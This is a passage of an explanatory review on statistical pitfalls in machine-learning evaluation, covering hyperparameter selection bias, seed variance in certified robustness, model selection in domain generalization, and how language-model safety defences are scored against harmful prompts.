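Gowal and colleagues' ReLU network gained 7.6 points from 500,000 extra images. If every doubling of the data helped equally, training on a fifth less data would lower the result by roughly 0.7 points, though this is a very rough estimate. Certified training may benefit less from extra data, especially at 8/255, where Mao and colleagues found that a common remedy for overfitting didn't help any of the six methods. But the estimate is as large as the expected effect of selection, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Retraining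 with both sets of chosen settings on all the training images, using new seeds, would remove the difference in data and most of the luck from individual runs.

In a smaller experiment, De Palma and colleagues did train new networks on the full training set after tuning. To tune, they set aside the same share of CIFAR-10, tried five values of the trade-off parameter for each of three methods, and chose the value with the lowest combined loss on the held-out images. The new networks' test results were still among the best for this type of network. At 2/255, SABR's clean and certified accuracy were both higher than originally published.

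This suggests that choosing the trade-off parameter on the test set does little harm. But De Palma and colleagues kept the other settings from their main experiments, and they had already tuned some of those on the test images. Choosing among only five values also leaves much less room for selection bias than a search with 300 trials.

### Lucky seeds among the chosen settings

Tuning can also favour settings that happened to do well with one seed. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main results and reported averages over three seeds in an appendix. Without selection bias, the main results would be above the three-seed average about half the time, but they are above it in 23 of 30 cases. On CIFAR-10, the average excess is 0.23 points. If the three seeds include the original one, the excess over the other two is about 0.34 points. This is a direct but rough estimate of how much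 seed luck contributed to the main results, and it is small compared with the gains from proper tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during their searches, then retrained the settings on the 2/255 fronts with three seeds each. The averages no longer formed fronts, because some settings were worse than others on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that when each setting is trained only once, "lucky" ones can enter a front while unlucky ones with a better average are left out.

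The largest standard deviation in their repeated runs was 0.5 points, and they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it is larger than that. By that rule, CROWN-IBP's improvement is significant and MTL-IBP's 0.13-point gain over the previous benchmark is not. The rule is too lenient for the noisiest methods, though, because when single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.7. Three of the twelve CIFAR-10 results from Mao and colleagues also had standard deviations above 0.5, the largest being 0.68.

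### When more tuning makes the choice worse

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher chose bad settings. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two problems. During a search, the current choice is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best earlier choice:

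$$\text{overtuning} = \text{true error of the current choice} - \text{lowest true error among all choices so far}$$

Suppose a search makes three successive choices.

| Choice | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Second | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Third | 11.2% | 12.1% |

The third choice looks 0.9 points better than it is. But the researcher lost only 0.2 points by continuing the search past the second choice, which had a true error of 11.9%. Schneider and colleagues also express this loss as a share of the best improvement over the first choice. Here it is 0.2 out of 0.5 points, or 40%. A value above 100% means that the final choice is worse than the first.

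They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments, leaving out runs in which tuning had improved the true result by less than 0.1 percentage points or the equivalent. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. Three collections showed very little overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

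In one collection with 14,400 searches, increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging over many splits into training and validation data also reduced overtuning. Longer searches increased the odds at first, but the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation, which Kaulen and colleagues used, made overtuning slightly more likely than random search did but reduced its size by about a quarter.

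These results suggest that overtuning should usually be mild in certified training on CIFAR-10, because a validation set of 10,000 images is 10 to 100 times larger than a single validation split in that collection. But a larger set doesn't remove the effect of chance on a single training run. The settings that dropped off Kaulen and colleagues' fronts after retraining are probably examples of overtuning caused by seeds.

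Training each setting with several seeds during the search would reduce this problem. Kaulen and colleagues considered this computationally infeasible, but it seems feasible for one of their benchmarks, judging by their own figures. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours on one graphics card and the final verification took 1,311. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced verification to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged. That saves about 1,100 hours, while training every setting with three seeds would add about 470. On Tiny ImageNet, the search alone took 1,577 hours and verification only 208, so three seeds per setting would add far more computing time than shorter verification could save.

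## Ten seeds, one architecture: how much provable robustness varies

In the certified training methods that Mao and colleagues tested, the spread in certified accuracy across seeds was at most 0.7 points. Minh Le and Phuong Cao found a spread more than forty times as large. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, they trained ten networks that differed only in their seed, and the best was provably robust on 83 percentage points more of the test images than the worst. They concluded that many published gains in certified accuracy are probably no larger than seed noise. But they used ordinary training, while the papers they criticise use methods designed to raise certified accuracy. Where researchers have repeated that kind of training, the results vary much less.

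### Ten networks for each data set

Le and Cao used a four-layer ResNet, small enough for a verifier to handle, and two data sets, MNIST and a set of photographs of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For the Mars photographs, the network has to decide whether each one shows frost. Le and Cao shrank these photographs to the size of MNIST digits and removed the colour.

For each data set, they trained ten networks with an ordinary classification loss, without adversarial or certified training. They stopped each run once accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars frost. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to certify each of the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The radius in the table is the largest permitted change to any pixel value.

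| Data set | Radius | Mean certified accuracy | Seed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

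Le and Cao stopped every run at the same accuracy, so clean accuracy had a spread of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost. They stress that the MNIST spread in certified accuracy is 360 to 500 times as large, but this ratio means little because the stopping rule keeps the spread in clean accuracy small.

The stopping rule may also have widened the spread in certified accuracy. Some networks probably reached the threshold after fewer epochs than others, and training length could affect how easy a network is to certify. Most papers train for a fixed number of epochs, so their results would not vary for this reason.

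### Why the spread is largest in the middle

Suppose two networks behave alike except that one tolerates changes to an image that are 0.001 larger. Both can be certified on nearly every image at a very small radius and on none at a large radius. Between those radii, certified accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows, so the 0.001 difference can separate the two networks by dozens of percentage points.

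On MNIST, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius. A spread of 28.9 points between seeds therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the radius a network tolerates, or a seventh of 0.007. That difference is still considerable, but much less startling than the spread in accuracy.

The same rough calculation for Mars frost gives a difference of about 0.0001, again a seventh of the mid-range radius. The seeds may therefore differ about as much on Mars frost as on MNIST. The spread is larger on MNIST because certified accuracy drops faster there, by 59 points as the radius grows by a third, compared with 38 points as the radius triples on Mars frost.

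A mean near one half also leaves the most room for variation. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have mean m, their standard deviation can be at most

$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

The standard deviation can be at most 50 points when the mean is 50%, but only 30 points when the mean is 90%. A mean near 50% doesn't guarantee a large spread, though. On Mars frost, the standard deviation is 6.0 points at means of both 48.4% and 77.3%. The highest standard deviation, 11.8 points, occurs at a mean of 39.1%. This is at the last radius tested, so the true peak may lie at a larger radius. The 11.8 may also be partly due to chance, because ten networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 22 points for the 11.8 and 4 to 11 points for the 6.0.

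### Do the results apply to certified training?

Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 on improving certified accuracy and noted the largest gain in each. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and they report that none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao considered the results unconvincing because every gain was below 11.8 points.

They also tested whether the Mars frost spread of 11.8 points was significantly larger than the gains. It was significantly larger than the second-largest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not the largest (p = 0.17). However, this spread is the highest of six, and the test assumes they chose its radius in advance, so this is another case of best-of-k selection. The other five spreads are all smaller than five of the eleven gains. The MNIST result doesn't have this problem, because even the lowest of its three spreads is twice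 the largest gain.

A more serious problem is that certified training produces much more consistent networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained small networks with IBP, the interval method, on MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), using ten seeds for each network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced CROWN-IBP and trained ten small MNIST networks five times each.

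| Source | Training and data | Mean certified accuracy | Seed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Cao | ordinary, MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| Jovanović and colleagues | IBP, MNIST, 0.3, fully connected network | 70.7% | 2.45 |
| Jovanović and colleagues | IBP, MNIST, 0.3, convolutional network | 86.1% | 0.56 |
| Jovanović and colleagues | IBP, FashionMNIST, 0.3, fully connected network | 41.5% | 1.82 |
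| Jovanović and colleagues | IBP, FashionMNIST, 0.3, convolutional network | 51.3% | 0.86 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CROWN-IBP, MNIST, 0.3 | 83.9–90.8% | 0.06–0.6 |
| Mao and colleagues | six methods, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.3–64.0% | 0.09–0.68 |

Several of these means are close to one half, which leaves plenty of room for variation, yet the spreads are small. The MNIST radius is also more than forty times larger than Le and Cao's.

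The training loss probably explains the difference. Ordinary training optimises a network only to classify the training images correctly, and networks that do this equally well can differ greatly in how fast their outputs change around an image. Certified training directly penalises predictions that can't be certified as robust, so the seed has less influence.

The verifier may add to the spread in ordinary networks. Le and Cao counted only the images certified within five minutes, so a low score could mean that a network was easy to fool or just hard to analyse. The verifier can add less to the spread in networks trained with certified training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) attacked and verified a published CROWN-IBP network on the full CIFAR-10 test set in *Certified Training*, the paper that introduced SABR. The network withstood the attack on 59.6% of the images, and the verifier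 certified 58.2%, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 1.4 points more.

The largest gain in Le and Cao's survey comes from Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of test images they could not certify fell from 55.88% with IBP to 46.03% with CROWN-IBP. The IBP figure came from an earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues' own best IBP network reached 53.68%, which reduces the gain to 7.65 points. When they repeated the CROWN-IBP training on different hardware, they got 45.50%. Given the spreads Mao and colleagues measured for these two methods, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so luck can't explain even the 7.65-point gain.

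The comparison's weakness was its baseline. Later versions of IBP came within 1.1 points of the certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for CROWN-IBP. An appendix to the paper lists standard deviations for the repeated MNIST runs, though not for the CIFAR-10 gain, so Le and Cao are not quite right that the paper gives no measure of uncertainty.

Their criticism is more justified for the smaller gains. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.0, and a gain of 2.04 points is only about twice that. With the 2.45 points that Jovanović and colleagues found for a small fully connected network, seven of the eleven gains would be less than two standard deviations. Certified training can also fail outright. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized network designs on CIFAR-10 with IBP, and with one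 combination of settings the worst network could not be certified on 97.9% of the images, compared with a median of 75.6%. One run per method isn't enough to tell whether a set-up is stable.

### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Le and Cao also asked whether a network that does well on some images does well on others. They split the 100 images into two halves, counted each network's certified images in each half, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten networks. The correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.31 and 0.83 on Mars frost.

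They took the method from Jordan, who found almost no such persistence in the clean accuracy of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. The network with the highest score on one half of the test images was not even above average on the other. Jordan separates the variance between seeds on a particular test set (test-set variance) from the variance that would remain on unlimited images of the same kind (distribution-wise variance). For a large test set, they are related by

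$$\text{test-set variance} \approx \text{distribution-wise variance} + \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here n is the number of test images, pᵢ is the share of networks that classify image i correctly, and the bar stands for the average over all images. The last term is the variance that would remain if all the networks were equally good and their errors on different images were independent. Unlike the distribution-wise variance, it shrinks as the test set grows.

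Jordan checked the assumption of independent errors on pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. When errors are independent, a network that does well on one half of the test set by luck is no more likely to do well on the other half.

How much networks trained from different seeds really differ depends on how long they are trained. Jordan's fully trained networks, with 64 epochs, would differ very little in accuracy on an unlimited set of test images. After only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on unlimited images, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the networks. Le and Cao stopped training as soon as their networks were accurate enough, so incomplete training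 might explain some of the persistence they found.

Real differences also appeared when Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on unfamiliar kinds of images. The estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but between 0.18 and 0.26 points on three other collections, including one of sketches. Certified accuracy after ordinary training may be a similar case, since ordinary training doesn't directly optimize for it either.

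With Le and Cao's 100 test images, the last term in Jordan's formula contributes a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too little to explain a spread of 28.9. The MNIST networks must really differ, and more test images would not make the spread go away.

For Mars frost, the limit of 5 points is close to most of the observed spreads, so luck with the images could account for much of them. The correlations give an estimate of how much. If two halves of a test have correlation r, a standard formula puts the share of the variance in the full score that would persist on new images at

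$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

| Data set | Radius | Correlation between halves | Observed spread (points) | Estimated spread on unlimited images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.007 | 0.99 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.73 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Even at the radius with the weakest correlation, the estimated real spread is about 4 points. This estimate is very uncertain, because a correlation of 0.31 across ten networks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

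The weak correlations on Mars frost concern Le and Cao because a seed that does well once may not do well again, but they also mean that the networks differ less than their scores suggest. The MNIST result should worry anyone who trains a single network more, since the seed largely determines how much robustness a verifier can certify.

### Choosing a network and judging a method

Le and Cao anticipate the objection that, because a certificate is a proof about one particular network, a researcher could train ten, keep the one with the highest certified accuracy and ignore the rest. They reply that this amounts to tuning the seed after seeing the results, and that large gains from changing the seed give little confidence that a network has learned the structure of the task.

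The objection is a good one for someone who wants to deploy a network. The proofs are valid however the network was found, and choosing among seeds is legitimate if the final score comes from fresh images. Jordan reaches a similar conclusion about the language model BERT-large, after fine-tuning it and the smaller BERT-base 1,000 times each. BERT-large's test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and real differences between the copies had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08, so training several copies and keeping the best is worthwhile. For BERT-base the figures were 0.80 and 0.21, so the copy with the best score is mostly just lucky.

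Choosing the best network would work very well with Le and Cao's MNIST networks. On Mars frost at a radius of 0.0006, the best of ten networks would on average score about 9 points above the mean on the images used to choose it. Its lead would shrink to about 4 points on new images, so choosing would still help, but the original score would be about 5 points too high.

The best network's certificates don't support a claim about a training method, because the next user will train with a new seed. A researcher could make the selection part of the method, as in "train ten networks and keep the best on validation images", but would then have to train ten networks with the rival method and select among them the same way.

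Researchers can also end up with a lucky seed without looking for one. Jovanović and colleagues tuned their MNIST settings with a single seed, and when they later tried nine others, the original seed had the highest certified accuracy for both networks. It reached 74.0% for the fully connected network, compared with a mean of 70.7%, and 86.8% for the convolutional one, compared with a mean of 86.1%. They acknowledge that this is expected after tuning on that seed. On FashionMNIST, where they reused the MNIST settings without retuning, the same seed was below average for one network and above average for the other.

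The number of seeds needed to judge a method depends on how much its results vary across seeds. With a spread of 0.7 points and three runs per method, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to confirm most of the gains in the survey. With a spread of 28.9 points, the standard error would still be 13 points after ten runs per method, and it would take about 155 runs per method for a gain of 9.85 points to reach three standard errors.

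## Robustness to new environments: when the selection rule decides the winner

In adversarial and certified training, researchers can choose settings fairly by holding back some training images, because the test images are of the same kind. This is harder in domain generalization, where they train a network on data from several environments (also called domains) and test it on one absent from training. PACS, a standard data set for this task, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three of these styles, measure accuracy on the fourth, and repeat until each style has been the test. A network counts as robust here if it copes with the change of style, rather than with an attacker.

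Suppose a model trained with one setting correctly classifies 96% of held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons, and a model trained with another setting classifies 94%. The second could still be better on sketches, because the first may rely on colours and textures that sketches lack. Testing both on held-out sketches would show which is better, but the method is supposed to work without any sketches.

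### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021) noted that some papers didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, so readers couldn't rule out that the test environment had influenced the choice. They built DomainBed, a public testbed that compares methods under the same conditions. The published version covers fourteen algorithms and seven image data sets, and they trained 58,000 networks for the experiments.

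The baseline is plain training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the images from all training environments and minimises the average loss. Most of the thirteen competing methods also use the differences between environments. CORAL, for example, pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every environment, and Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

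For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, so ERM had the same number of trials as the other algorithms. They used 80% of the data from each environment for training or final scoring and 20% for choosing hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. Their standard errors therefore include variation from the hyperparameter search, which error bars across seeds usually leave out.

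They applied three selection rules:

| Rule | How it chooses the settings | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Highest accuracy on held-out images pooled from the training environments | The new environment resembles the training environments |
| Leave-one-environment-out | Train one network without each training environment, take the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted environments, and retrain on all of them | Training and test environments come from a common population of environments |
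| Test-environment validation (the "oracle") | Highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment | Labelled images from the test environment are available |

Oracle selection uses only the final checkpoint for each of the 20 settings, which rules out early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but don't consider it a valid benchmarking method. Unlike the tuning on test images in certified training, it uses different images for choosing and for scoring. Its advantage therefore comes from real information about the new environment rather than from luck with particular images.

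### Small leads over plain training

The table shows average accuracy over the seven data sets for ERM, the four strongest alternatives and Group DRO. The paper gives standard errors only for individual data sets, so the standard errors of the averages below are calculated from those, assuming the data sets are independent.

| Algorithm | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
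|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 0.3% | 63.2 ± 0.2% | 68.7 ± 0.1% |
| CORAL | 67.5 ± 0.2% | 65.0 ± 0.5% | 69.2 ± 0.1% |
| SagNet | 67.2 ± 0.2% | 63.6 ± 0.5% | 68.7 ± 0.1% |
| Mixup | 66.7 ± 0.2% | 63.8 ± 0.7% | 69.0 ± 0.1% |
| MLDG | 66.7 ± 0.2% | 64.0 ± 0.3% | 68.7 ± 0.1% |
| Group DRO | 64.8 ± 0.2% | 62.7 ± 0.2% | 67.9 ± 0.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-environment-out. They also concluded that no improvement is statistically significant. CORAL's lead is about three of these rough standard errors under each rule, but CORAL is also the best of thirteen rivals. If all thirteen were as good as ERM and each average had a standard error of 0.2 points, the best would still lead by about 0.3 points by chance. CORAL may have a small real advantage on these data sets, and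 they recommend either CORAL or ERM to practitioners.

Earlier papers had reported larger gains, partly because they compared methods that used different networks. Using a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18 raised ERM's average accuracy by 5.3 points on the five data sets not based on MNIST, more than any algorithm did. RSC, a 2020 method, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, but in DomainBed it reached 85.2% with training-environment validation, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

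### How the rule changes the result

ERM's average varies by 5.5 points across the three selection rules, far more than the leading algorithms differ under any one of them. A paper that uses the oracle for its own method and training-environment validation for ERM can therefore report a gain where none exists. In such a comparison, all thirteen other algorithms would beat ERM, including Group DRO, which would lead it by 1.3 points despite being worse under every rule.

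Selecting models with the oracle instead of training-environment validation raises ERM's average by 2.1 points, and 1.9 of those points come from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each environment is a camera location. On the other five data sets, the oracle adds an average of 0.3 points.

Colored MNIST shows why validating on training environments can mislead. Its images are digits whose colour helps to predict the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) explains that the relation between colour and label is similar in two of the three environments but reversed in the third. Validation on held-out images from the two similar environments therefore favours networks that rely on colour, which fail badly in the third.

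One algorithm, IRM, is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment, which should keep it from relying on colour. On Colored MNIST, it beats ERM by 0.5 points with training-environment validation and by 9.9 points with the oracle. IRM can evidently produce better networks, but validation on the training environments doesn't identify them.

The average ranking can change too. In the first version of DomainBed, which had nine algorithms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that IRM came eighth with training-environment validation and second with the oracle. CORAL came first with training-environment validation, and MMD, a related method, came first under the other two rules. In the published version, CORAL came first under all three rules, and MMD was last or nearly last. Most of MMD's decline came from a single data set, DomainNet, where its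 accuracy with training-environment validation fell from 39.4% to 23.4%. The 23.4% figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that at least one of the three repeats went badly wrong.

The choice of checkpoint can have the same effect. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested combinations of domain generalization techniques on motion-sensor data. With one network, the combined techniques scored 1.03 points below ERM when the checkpoint was chosen using data from the training environments, but 2.80 points above it at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy in the target environment. The second figure includes some selection bias because it comes from the highest score of the training run.

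### Is a method without a selection rule incomplete?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that anyone who proposes a domain generalization method should also specify how to choose its settings. Every such method and every selection rule rests on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. A method that works only with the right penalty strength leaves much of the original problem unsolved if it comes with no way to find that strength. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results, for which settings are chosen using data from the test environment, as a step in research if researchers label them clearly, limit access to that environment and give the baselines the same access.

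One objection is that users often have some labelled data from the target environment. *Project and Probe* (2023), which proposes a method for adapting to a new environment with few examples, argues that such data can be easy to collect and reveals a lot about which features work there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves say that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would most easily start by labelling a few.

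This is a good reason to study a different task, but it doesn't justify the oracle as it is normally used, because a few labelled images can't replace a large validation set. If two settings disagree on 20 of 100 target images, the standard error of the difference is about √20, or 4.5 images, which is 4.5 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal a ten-point gap like IRM's on Colored MNIST, but not the gaps of a point or less that separate most methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a small oracle set and found the variance "unacceptably high". *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) tuned with cross-validation on as few as four target images, and mostly lost no more than 10% compared with using a large validation set. That may be acceptable to a user, but it is too imprecise for ranking methods.

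*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that training on labelled target images often gives better results than using them only for model selection. A fair test of a method that needs target labels for tuning would therefore compare it with plain training on the same labels.

A better rule based only on the training environments would avoid the problem, but nobody has found a reliable one. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two data sets and fixed it before testing it on two others. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy, then chooses the one that does best on held-out training environments, with a penalty for uneven results. It beat ordinary pooled validation in five of the 14 test environments and did worse in the other nine. The average gain, with the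 two data sets weighted equally, was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96.

Some researchers still use the test environment for validation. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its hyperparameters this way, following earlier work, though its method also beat the baselines when validation used only the training environment. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also validated on the test environment. Even when papers avoid this practice, test results can affect choices made before validation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers may have used such results to set the ranges from which DomainBed draws its hyperparameters.

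### Plain training with newer pretrained models

The finding that tuned plain training (ERM) is hard to beat needs qualification for newer models. DomainBed started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while recent work often starts from CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images and can classify many images without further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on a few environments can weaken this ability, and several newer methods beat ERM by preventing that loss.

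Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared methods that started from the same CLIP-type network on five DomainBed data sets. The network averaged 71.5% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after ERM. CORAL did no better, at 65.0%, but CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1%. CLIPood's 12.6-point lead over ERM is far too large to be due to the choice of seed. However, they used the settings that each method's developers recommended instead of tuning all the methods equally, so ERM may have been under-tuned.

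The baselines in other papers suggest it was. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) and *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), which proposes the HAM method, used the same five data sets and networks of about the same size.

| Source | ERM | Best specialised method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teterwak and colleagues (2023) | 61.1% | 78.5% (CAR-FT) | 17.4 points |
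| Teterwak and colleagues (2024) | 65.5% | 78.1% (CLIPood) | 12.6 |
| *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* | 74.3% | 79.0% (HAM) | 4.7 |

The best methods score within a point of each other, while the ERM baselines differ by 13 points. The reported lead therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers trained ERM. The pretrained weights may explain part of the difference.

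ERM++ is an attempt to make plain training as good as possible. It trains for longer, averages the weights over the course of training, retrains on the validation images once it has fixed the training length, and updates only some of the network's layers, but it adds no new loss term. It reached 78.6%, level with the best specialised methods. Some of that came from better starting weights, taken from DINOv2. Starting from CLIP, it reached 76.9%, 1.6 points less than CAR-FT, which also uses CLIP's text encoder. Teterwak and colleagues (2023) seem to have chosen the starting weights by accuracy on the test environments, so test results influenced this recipe too. Weight averaging is also the main idea behind some specialised methods, so whether ERM++ is still plain training is partly a matter of definition.

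Another way to protect pretrained features is to leave them unchanged and train only a simple classifier on top. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) did this with a large CLIP model on PACS. Plain training on the pooled environments and the paper's own method both averaged 98.59%. PACS can no longer be used to separate good methods when the pretrained model is this strong.

Such scores may not measure generalization to an unseen environment. Teterwak and colleagues (2023) checked samples of 200 images against a web collection similar to CLIP's training data and found near-exact copies of 9% of the PACS images and 8% of those from Office-Home, another standard data set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns more broadly that web-scale data already contain many of the test styles.

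The largest recent comparison with equal tuning covers networks that combine video, sound, text or other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks, tried 11 settings per method and data set, and selected among them using data from the training environments. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their results are more favourable. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised tasks such as multimodal jigsaw puzzles, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of the main comparisons with several training environments. Its lead ranged from 1.0 points in sentiment analysis to 8.3 in diagnosing motor faults, and averaged 3.5. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck, even though eight of the ten comparisons use the same two video data sets.

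The same study also tested large pretrained models without further training. On videos of people, animals and cartoon characters, a CLIP model reached 91.1%, while the best specialised method using video and sound reached 71.0%. On first-person kitchen videos, where the actions are harder to tell apart, the best pretrained model reached 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM and 64.9% for the best specialised method.

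## Language-model defences: few prompts, one sample and an imperfect judge

Tests of language-model defences often use only a few hundred requests, whereas the image experiments used up to 10,000 labelled test pictures. The model's reply to the same request can also change between attempts, and a second model usually classifies the reply as harmful or not. Chance can therefore move these scores by several points, compared with a typical spread between seeds of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

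### How a defence gets its score

A defence is meant to stop a language model from helping with harmful requests. It may be extra training, an added instruction, or a guard model (a separate classifier that blocks requests or replies). To score it, researchers send the defended model a fixed list of harmful prompts and collect one or more replies to each. A judge, usually another language model, then marks each reply as safe or harmful. The failure rate is the share of replies marked harmful or, in some papers, the share of prompts with at least one such reply.

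*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the common prompt sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them to between 40 and 159. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Software details also affect the score. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with the same 100 prompts in five reasonable set-ups, which differed in, for example, the template around the prompt and the numerical precision of the weights. The failure rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of this range may be due to chance, but if a paper copies a rival's score from an earlier publication, its comparison could be off by this much.

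### A five-point gain on 100 prompts

Suppose an old defence fails on 10 of 100 prompts and a new one fails on 5 of 100. The two failure rates have standard errors of 3.0 and 2.2 percentage points. If the defences were tested on separate sets of prompts, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt, as with the paired images earlier. The standard error of the difference is then

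$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. The more their failures overlap, the smaller the error.

| Both fail | Only the old defence fails | Only the new defence fails | ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt | 9 | 4 | 0.08 | 3.6 points |
| 4 prompts | 6 | 1 | 0.54 | 2.6 |
| 5 prompts | 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.2 |

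In the last row, which is the best possible case for the new defence, only five prompts changed. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the same direction 6% of the time. A five-point gain from these failure rates on 100 prompts therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however the failures overlap.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts a test needs. An 80% chance of detecting this five-point gain requires about 430 prompts without pairing and about 210 with the overlap in the middle row.

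Small prompt sets are enough to detect large effects, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. If a defence lowers the failure rate from 60% to 10% on 50 prompts, the gain is about six standard errors, even without pairing the results by prompt.

### How much replies vary

A language model normally chooses each word, or part of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely candidate. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Each reply was labelled as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts did not get the same label on all 20 replies. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the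 majority label on 92.5% of prompts.

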